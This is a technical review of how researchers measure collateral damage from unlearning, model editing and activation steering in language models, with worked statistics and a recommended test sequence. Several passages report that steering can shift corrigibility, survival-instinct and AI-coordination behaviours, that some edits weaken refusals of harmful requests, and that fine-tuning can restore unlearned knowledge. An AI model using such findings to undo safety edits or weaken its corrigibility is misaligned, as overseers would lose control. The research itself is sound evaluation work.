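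When the forget set is large and varied, many retained examples can be neighbours of something in it. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 5,000 images to forget and found the nearest retained image of the same class for each. These neighbours included 4,575 different images, or 13% of the retain set. The share would usually be far smaller when forgetting a single person or topic.

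Adding more general text to the retain set doesn't necessarily help. *RA²* (2026) compared a retain set of 500 Wikipedia passages with one of 25, repeated to keep the amount of training the same. The MMLU score was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. On questions close to the forgotten subject, the score was higher with 25 passages (51.8%) than with 500 (41.8%). Results for intermediate sizes were irregular, so this difference may be noise, but there is no sign that a larger random sample better protects knowledge close to the forgotten subject.

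Even training on every retained example can leave nearby cases unprotected. Dolgova and Stich prove this for random labelling in logistic regression. Suppose the only retained input is $(1, 0)$, with a score of 1, and the forgotten input is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A retrained model has weights $(1, 0)$. Random labelling drives the forgotten input's score to 0 while the retain term keeps the retained input's score at 1, which requires weights of $(1, -1.33)$. The score of a new input $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has cosine similarity 0.96 to the forgotten one, then falls from 0.6 to −0.47, and its predicted class changes.

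Xu and colleagues sample the neighbours more often. They rank the retained examples by distance from the forget set and give each the weight

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha\,|\mathcal{D}_r|}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the retain set that gets extra weight and $\beta$ is the largest possible bonus. With 1,000 retained examples, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 4$, the nearest 200 make up 43% of the samples instead of 20%. The distances changed by an average of only 1.1% during training, so computing them once was enough.

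The next table shows the effect of adding this sampling to the rest of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, so lower is better for forgotten facts and higher is better for neighbours. Adversarial prompts are questions designed to draw out the forgotten facts.

| Version | Forgotten facts, all tests | Adversarial prompts only | Neighbouring facts |
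|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbours weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbours weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Weighting the neighbours recovered about a quarter of their lost score and hardly changed overall forgetting. But the adversarial prompts then drew out more of the forgotten facts, perhaps because strengthening related knowledge also preserves some ways of retrieving them.

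Dahal and colleagues go further by training directly on neighbours. For each forgotten fact, they take ten related facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, and add the ordinary training loss on those facts to the NPO loss. On Mistral-7B, this raised the score on retained facts from 0.717 with NPO alone to 0.839, with almost complete forgetting in both cases. But the unedited model had scored only 0.653, so the higher score reflects better answers rather than closeness to the original. On Llama-3-8B, NPO alone had the higher retained score, at 0.938 compared with 0.698, but it forgot much less, scoring 0.635 for direct forgetting compared with a perfect 1 when neighbours were included.

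Choosing neighbours by topic may miss some of the damage. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) distinguishes facts directly connected to the forgotten person, facts about similar people, and questions with a similar sentence structure. It cites earlier work in which performance dropped most on the questions with similar structure. A model that learns not to answer "Where was this author born?" may also become worse at answering the same question about an unrelated author.

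### The conflict with durable removal

A small update can leave the unwanted knowledge in place. For example, if an early layer retrieves a fact and a later layer passes it to the output, a slight change to the later layer can suppress the answer while the early layer still retrieves the fact. Further training may then restore the connection without teaching the fact again.

Yin and colleagues examined this problem in 14 unlearning methods and three sizes of Llama model. The models had learned facts about fictitious authors, so a model trained without the forget set was available for comparison. For each answer, Yin and colleagues chose the token position where the model was least certain and computed the margin

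$$m = \ln p(\text{correct token}) - \ln p(\text{most likely alternative})$$

For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.05 and the best alternative has 0.4, the margin is −2.1. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the average margin on the forget set stayed above that of the model never trained on that data. In the one exception, the model had lost its general usefulness. A little further training on part of the forgotten data restored much of the rest, and the margin helped predict how much.

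Yin and colleagues trace this to the balance between the two loss terms. NPO and similar losses stop lowering an answer's probability once it is unlikely, while the retain term keeps reinforcing words and patterns that the forget and retain sets share. About 44% of the word pairs in the forget set's questions and answers also appeared in the retain set. Training for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the two terms still balance at the same point. For some of the methods, including RMU, the explanation relies on an assumption about the retain term, although direct measurements support the conclusion in most cases.

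*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that when fine-tuning brings back unlearned knowledge, similar sentence structure contributes more than a shared topic. Ordinary fine-tuning on text about other topics could therefore weaken the unlearning by accident.

Compressing a model can undo a small edit, because storing weights in fewer bits rounds each one to the nearest value on a coarse grid. With a spacing of 0.1, an original weight of 0.42 and an edited weight of 0.44 both become 0.4, so the edit to that weight is lost. Larger edits are more likely to survive rounding but also more likely to damage the model.

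Margin Calibration, the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose, keeps pushing until each token's margin reaches that of the model trained without the forget set. It adds this term to an existing unlearning method:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\kappa(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})}\big)$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the current margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the target and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the push weakens near the target. This push depends on the remaining gap, whereas NPO's depends on how unlikely the answer already is. A KL term on unrelated instructions limits other changes. After further training on forgotten data, the average overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten ones was 0.41 without the extra term and 0.18 with it.

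The main drawback was worse performance on retained data. The method also greatly overshot its target. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 nats below that of the retrained model, which had never seen the data. The forgotten answers were therefore far less likely than if the model had never learned them, so the resulting model differed from both the original and the retrained one.

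Weight Divergence Regularization, a method from 2025 that Wybitul and colleagues included in their tests, rewards distance from the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. This is the opposite of a limit on weight distance, although the ordinary loss still protects performance on retained text. In their experiments, the increase in retain loss was on a scale about a hundred times larger than with RMU. The two aims aren't strictly incompatible, since a large distance in weights needn't mean a large distance in outputs. A model retrained from scratch could do both. The difficulty is finding such a model by editing the original.

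Forgetting limits can also make an update last longer. Chen and colleagues trained unlearned models further on harmless data and measured how much of the forgetting remained. PTP-U kept 70%, while a version with the same KL term in its recovery stage but no forgetting limits kept 48%. RMU kept 62% but had lower general ability. The limits cover only the questions and answers that Chen and colleagues included, so the model may still reveal the same knowledge when asked other questions.

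McKinney and colleagues accept that later training can weaken unlearning and restore the effect afterwards. They save the weight change that K-FADE made and add it to the newly fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_0)$$

This takes almost no computation, and K-FADE's saved change worked better on fine-tuned models than those of the other methods tested. The approach suits a company that fine-tunes its own models or offers fine-tuning as a service. It gives no protection once other people have a copy of the weights, because they can fine-tune the model and leave the saved change out.

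## Measuring damage and why some of it goes unnoticed

Developers approve an edit when it passes a few tests, so they don't notice damage that those tests miss. A test can miss damage because it covers the wrong abilities or because of how it scores the model's behaviour. The table lists the usual measures and a weakness of each.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on fixed text | Average probability of each next token in human writing | Losses on some tokens that gains on others offset |
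| Perplexity of generated text | How predictable a second model finds the edited model's writing | Repetition |
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | Whole next-token predictions before and after | Changes on other kinds of prompt |
| Benchmark accuracy | The number of correct answers before and after | Right answers lost while wrong ones become right |
| Answer changes | The outcome of each question before and after | Damage to answers the model has to write out |
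| Free generation | Complete written answers | Errors that the judge overlooks |

### Perplexity

Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so large changes can cancel out. Suppose a model gives two successive tokens of a test passage a probability of 0.25 each, and an edit changes these to 0.5 and 0.125. The product is still 0.0625, so perplexity stays at 4 although both predictions have changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) make this argument about compressed models, which store their weights in fewer bits or leave some out. They found that the changes in individual tokens' log-probabilities looked like symmetric noise, which leaves the average the same however large it is.

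Researchers also use a second model to score the text that an edited model writes. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, did this after steering nine small models toward emotions such as calm and desperation. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, making the steering ten times stronger lowered perplexity from 60.5 to 19.6. Perplexity fell because the text had collapsed into repeated words, which are easy to predict, not because it had improved. In the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, the same increase raised perplexity from 14.9 to 1,870.

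Collapse can therefore raise or lower this measure, and a fall doesn't prove collapse. A Gemma-2 model had the largest relative fall, from 29.8 to 5.0, but Jeong classed its output as coherent. Measuring how varied the text is would detect repetition, but someone still has to read a sample.

### From KL divergence to changed choices

KL divergence compares whole predictions and is never negative, so a gain on one token can't offset a loss on another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show how much more KL divergence can reveal than accuracy. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and varied the weight of the penalty that protects old keys. They then tested the model on prompts whose answers should have stayed the same. The accuracy column gives the share of prompts on which the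 model preferred the correct answer to the one the edit inserted. The other two columns concern only the first token of the model's answer.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | KL (nats) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

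With the usual penalty, accuracy fell by less than two points, but the model's top-ranked token changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts. The accuracy measures also ranked ten editing methods inconsistently across datasets. The rank correlation between CounterFact and ZsRE was 0.28 for one kind of accuracy and −0.09 for another, compared with 0.75 for KL.

KL closely matches the penalty partly because the penalty limits changes in a layer's output and KL measures changes in the predictions that depend on that output. KL also doesn't measure whether a change makes the model worse. For example, a model may start an answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts", which isn't necessarily an error.

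It is also hard to tell from a KL figure how many of a model's choices have changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or randomly disturbed copies. For a given model and type of text, the share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly as the square root of KL, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changed tokens. The square root follows from the quadratic formula for KL, because a small shift in the scores changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift's size, but changes KL in proportion to the square of that size.

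The constant in this relation varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text, which corresponds to 1.3% to 5.7% of the top choices changing at 0.01 nats. Felicio attributes most of the variation between types of text to averaging. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01 nats, the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 nat and the others have zero, the average KL is still 0.01 nats, but the average square root is 0.01. On arithmetic problems, a few tokens account for most of the KL, so fewer choices change at a given average KL than on ordinary prose.

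Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is easier to interpret than KL. In Felicio's tests, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Felicio also compared copies across different models and texts, in pairs whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1%.

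These results may not carry over to deliberate edits. Compression widened and narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about equally often, but an edit may shift many predictions in the same direction.

### Counting answer changes

Benchmark accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues used seven benchmarks to test six ways of storing weights in fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

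Suppose a developer tests an edit on 1,500 questions, and 60 answers turn wrong while 45 turn right. Accuracy falls by $15/1500$, or one percentage point, although $105/1500$, or 7%, of the outcomes have changed. To find the uncertainty, score each question −1 if its answer turned wrong, +1 if it turned right and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of −0.01 and a variance of $0.07 - 0.01^2 = 0.0699$. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is then

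$$-0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0699}{1500}} \approx -0.01 \pm 0.013$$

or from about −2.3 to +0.3 points. The data are consistent with a loss of more than two points and with a slight gain. If the developer knew only the two overall accuracies, say 70% and 69%, and treated them as independent samples, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

The number of changed answers determines how precisely a test can measure a loss. If 7% of outcomes change, a test needs about 2,700 questions to narrow the confidence interval to one point on either side.

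Many wrong answers turn right by accident, even though most changes to a wrong answer on a four-choice test should lead to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. In Llama 2 70B, the probability of the top option exceeded that of the second by an average of 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily. In one compressed version, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. If the model in the example began with 1,050 right answers and 450 wrong ones, 5.7% of the right answers would have turned wrong and 10% of the wrong ones would have turned right.

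This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In Dutta and colleagues' tests on MMLU, including them raised the total by 43%, which would turn the 7% in the example into about 10%. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many changed answers did worse in open conversation. Answer changes on a multiple-choice test may therefore give some warning of damage to writing, but the comparison covered only compressed models.

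### Supplying the correct prefix

Many editing studies score an answer token by token while giving the model the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have written "Illinois Institute of Technology". Once it is given "Massachusetts", the model will probably get the other three words right and score 75%, even though it doesn't know the answer.

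Liu, Xu and colleagues measured this effect with the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 ZsRE questions. With the prefix supplied, the model scored 40.6% on the roughly one third of questions where its own answer agreed with the dataset, and 37.6% on the rest. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows. Requiring an exact match undercounts correct answers. Even when the model's answer agreed with the dataset, the exact wording matched only 0.5% of the time.

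After MEMIT edits with the usual penalty, the model's score on unrelated ZsRE questions with the prefix supplied rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, but its most likely first token stayed the same on only 43.6% of them. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the edits had slightly improved the model.

Supplying the prefix also makes edits look more successful than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model had to write its own answer, because one wrong token leads to others. The weakest methods lost the most. Free generation is closer to actual use, but it needs a judge to recognise correct answers in different words, and the judge can make mistakes.

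### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj's study set explicit limits on capability loss and checked whether edits that met those limits would also meet them on new questions. It covered instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study steered each model up and down on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

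Raj divided the examples of each behaviour into three parts, using the first to compute the steering vector and the second to find the layer where steering had the largest effect. Raj then chose a strength within the budget, as described earlier, from four options in each direction plus zero. A strength met the budget if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Raj calls the largest effects available at each budget the behaviour-capability frontier.

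Raj then froze every setting and tested it on the third part of the examples and on 1,172 to 1,500 unused questions from each benchmark. A setting passed if the 95% interval for its effect was still above zero and it again met the budget on all three benchmarks.

| Permitted loss | Settings with some steering | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

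The average steering effect was nearly the same on the new data (0.124) as on the data used for selection (0.125). Most failures were on the capability tests. At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. No single benchmark could have replaced the three, because the one that limited the steering differed between models.

The low survival rate with a one-point budget may partly reflect the sampling noise that Raj warns about. In the 1,500-question example, if an edit changes 7% of the outcomes without any net loss, its interval extends about 1.3 points either way. The edit can then meet a one-point budget only if measured accuracy happens to rise by at least 0.3 points. A setting chosen for such a lucky result needs similar luck on all three sets of new questions to survive.

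The settings for the three-point budget also caused damage that the protected benchmarks had not shown. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, though the 95% interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

Each of those conditions used 64 GSM8K questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points. If a quarter of the outcomes changed, the interval would extend about 12 points either way, and a real loss of 10 points would usually go unconfirmed. The 42 unconfirmed results are therefore weak evidence that those settings were harmless. The average is more informative, but it is less precise than an average over 56 separate samples, because every condition used the same questions. Losses tended to be larger with larger edits (rank correlation 0.57), which suggests that the decline wasn't just noise.

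A similar gap between multiple-choice tests and written arithmetic appeared in CrispEdit's table, after plain fine-tuning.

Raj also had the models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
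| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased slightly whichever way Raj steered it, even though steering had controlled it on the multiple-choice test.

These averages leave out some of the worst damage. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole set before rating. All 12 involved Llama 3.1, seven when steering refusal down and five when steering hallucination up. Raj reports these cases separately, but anyone comparing only the ratings would miss them.

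### Controls with the same KL divergence

A steering vector can change a test score simply by disturbing the model. Researchers usually check for this by adding random vectors of the same length. But vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts, so this check may compare a disruptive vector with a nearly harmless one.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) instead give the real and random vectors the same KL divergence. Without looking at the target behaviour, they adjust each vector's strength until the divergence over 16 tokens, averaged over a set of neutral prompts, is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. In the earlier example with sensitivities of 100 and 1, matching the divergence would require a step along the first axis to be ten times shorter than one along the second.

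Their main test steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and measured the change in the score gap between two fixed answers. They compared the real vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

- The first kind pointed in completely random directions.
- The second kind was random within the eight directions along which activations varied most.
- The third kind used the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but swapped the positive and negative example in each pair with probability one half before averaging.

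The real vector shifted the score gap by 4.23, and no vector of the first two kinds matched it. The completely random vectors still shifted the gap by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. In Raj's experiments, by contrast, random vectors with matched KL had almost no effect on average, so the effect of a random disturbance has to be measured for each model and test.

Four of the 320 vectors made from swapped pairs had a larger effect than the real vector, so the comparison missed the strict significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Swapping turned out to be a poor way to remove the concept. If every pair differed by the same vector $d$, any average with random signs would be a multiple of $d$, and after adjusting for KL, every control would be the real vector or its exact opposite. The actual pairs are less uniform, but a quarter of the controls still had a cosine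 above 0.5 with the real vector. The four with larger effects had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

These results show that direction matters, because reversing the real vector changed the score gap by −3.90 at the same KL, which a generic disturbance wouldn't explain. But the real vector isn't unique, since controls with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect on average. The comparison also tests only what causes the steering effect, so a vector can pass it and still do a lot of collateral damage.

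Luo and colleagues also tested whether the steered models corrected mistakes or just contradicted the user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. The exception was Qwen with one of the scoring methods.

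The result reversed when the models generated text freely. Human raters found that steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points, which was not significant. An automatic judge would have been cheaper, but its agreement with the human ratings was too low, at 0.56 on a measure where Luo and colleagues had required at least 0.80.

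### Side effects on other behaviours

General ability tests are a poor guide to how a model treats its users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five methods to steer three models, aiming to reduce hallucination or bias or to remove refusals, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political answers. The worst decline in a social behaviour was 76%.

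Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another. Averaging those two shifts gives 1.5% to the left, which makes the effect look negligible. Siu and colleagues instead square the changes, average them, and take the square root, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. For these two shifts, the result is about 26.5%.

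All these side effects occurred even though Siu and colleagues had rejected any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 nats on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. But the filter measured only the first token of the answers, and ordinary instructions rarely call for political views.

Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, ranging from coding problems to messages from angry customers, so that each behaviour could appear. They also tested the common shortcut of treating a steering vector as safe if it has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. This similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. Even steering toward a harmless-looking aim, such as better-structured output, can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests, according to *Steering Externalities* and *Analysing the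 Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026).

An aggregate score can also hide which outputs an edit has changed. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs before fine-tuning but mainly unrelated outputs afterwards, and the aggregate scores concealed the difference. A score that counted only how many outputs were suppressed, for example, would be the same whether steering removed 20 stereotyped outputs or 20 unrelated ones. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions, which makes it harder to steer one behaviour without changing others.

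Side effects also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models using 15 measures. For 13 methods on the smaller model, including prompting and fine-tuning, they compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The intended effect usually changed little, but 11 of the 13 methods reduced the answers' relevance to the instruction more in the other languages than in English, and 9 did the same to fluency. With the common method of adding the difference between average activations, relevance, scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, while the intended effect was 0.31 in both.

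On both models, any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects overall. This result depends partly on how the side effects are combined. Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave eleven kinds equal weight, and individual methods beat prompting on some of them. Prompting is still a useful baseline, because an edit can do less damage than other edits yet more damage than asking the model for the behaviour.

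### The dispute over persona vectors and MMLU

Persona vectors are activation directions for character traits, such as evil or sycophancy. The researchers who introduced them also proposed preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector while a model trains on data that would otherwise teach it the trait. In their summary, they reported little or no loss of capability, as measured by MMLU.

One reader objected that the researchers' own graph for the evil trait showed a substantial loss. The reader estimated from the graph that, at a steering coefficient of 1.0, the trait score fell from about 90% to 50%, while MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to 50%.

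Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a fall from 58% to 50% removes about a quarter of the model's advantage over chance. It is hard to describe that as little or no degradation, and the eight-point drop would exceed even Raj's five-point budget. The summary may be fair for weaker steering or for other traits. A clearer report would state how much accuracy the model loses at the steering strength needed to reduce the trait by a given amount. It would also include a test of written answers, because MMLU alone could understate the damage.

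### A sound sequence of tests

Together, these studies suggest the following order of work:

1. **Write down the target behaviour, the protected abilities and the permitted loss.** Set aside test questions that will play no part in choosing the edit, and make sure there are enough of them to measure a loss of the permitted size.
2. **Choose the layer and strength on separate data.** Keep "no edit" as an option, and try closely spaced strengths, because damage can begin suddenly.
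3. **Freeze the setting and run the reserved questions.** Count the answers that turned wrong and those that turned right, and calculate the interval from the paired results. If the edit fails, a revised version needs new questions.
4. **Compare predictions before and after the edit.** Measure KL divergence and total variation on ordinary text, and separately on material close to the target, where weight edits and unlearning often damage neighbouring knowledge.
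5. **Check what caused the intended effect.** For steering, compare the vector with random vectors at the same KL divergence, with its own reversal and with a plain prompt. Include cases in which the desired response is the opposite one, such as a user who is right.
6. **Have the model write complete answers without a supplied prefix.** Count endless or repetitive answers as failures, and have people check a sample of any automatic judge's ratings.
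7. **Test abilities and behaviours that had no role in choosing the edit.** These should include multi-step arithmetic, other languages, treatment of users and responses to harmful requests.
8. **Before reporting that an edit did no harm, confirm that the tests could have detected harm.** Luo and colleagues recommend a similar check for steering effects, using vectors with a known similarity to the real one. For collateral damage, a developer could run the same tests on a deliberately excessive version of the edit, then on progressively weaker ones, to find the smallest damage they reliably detect.
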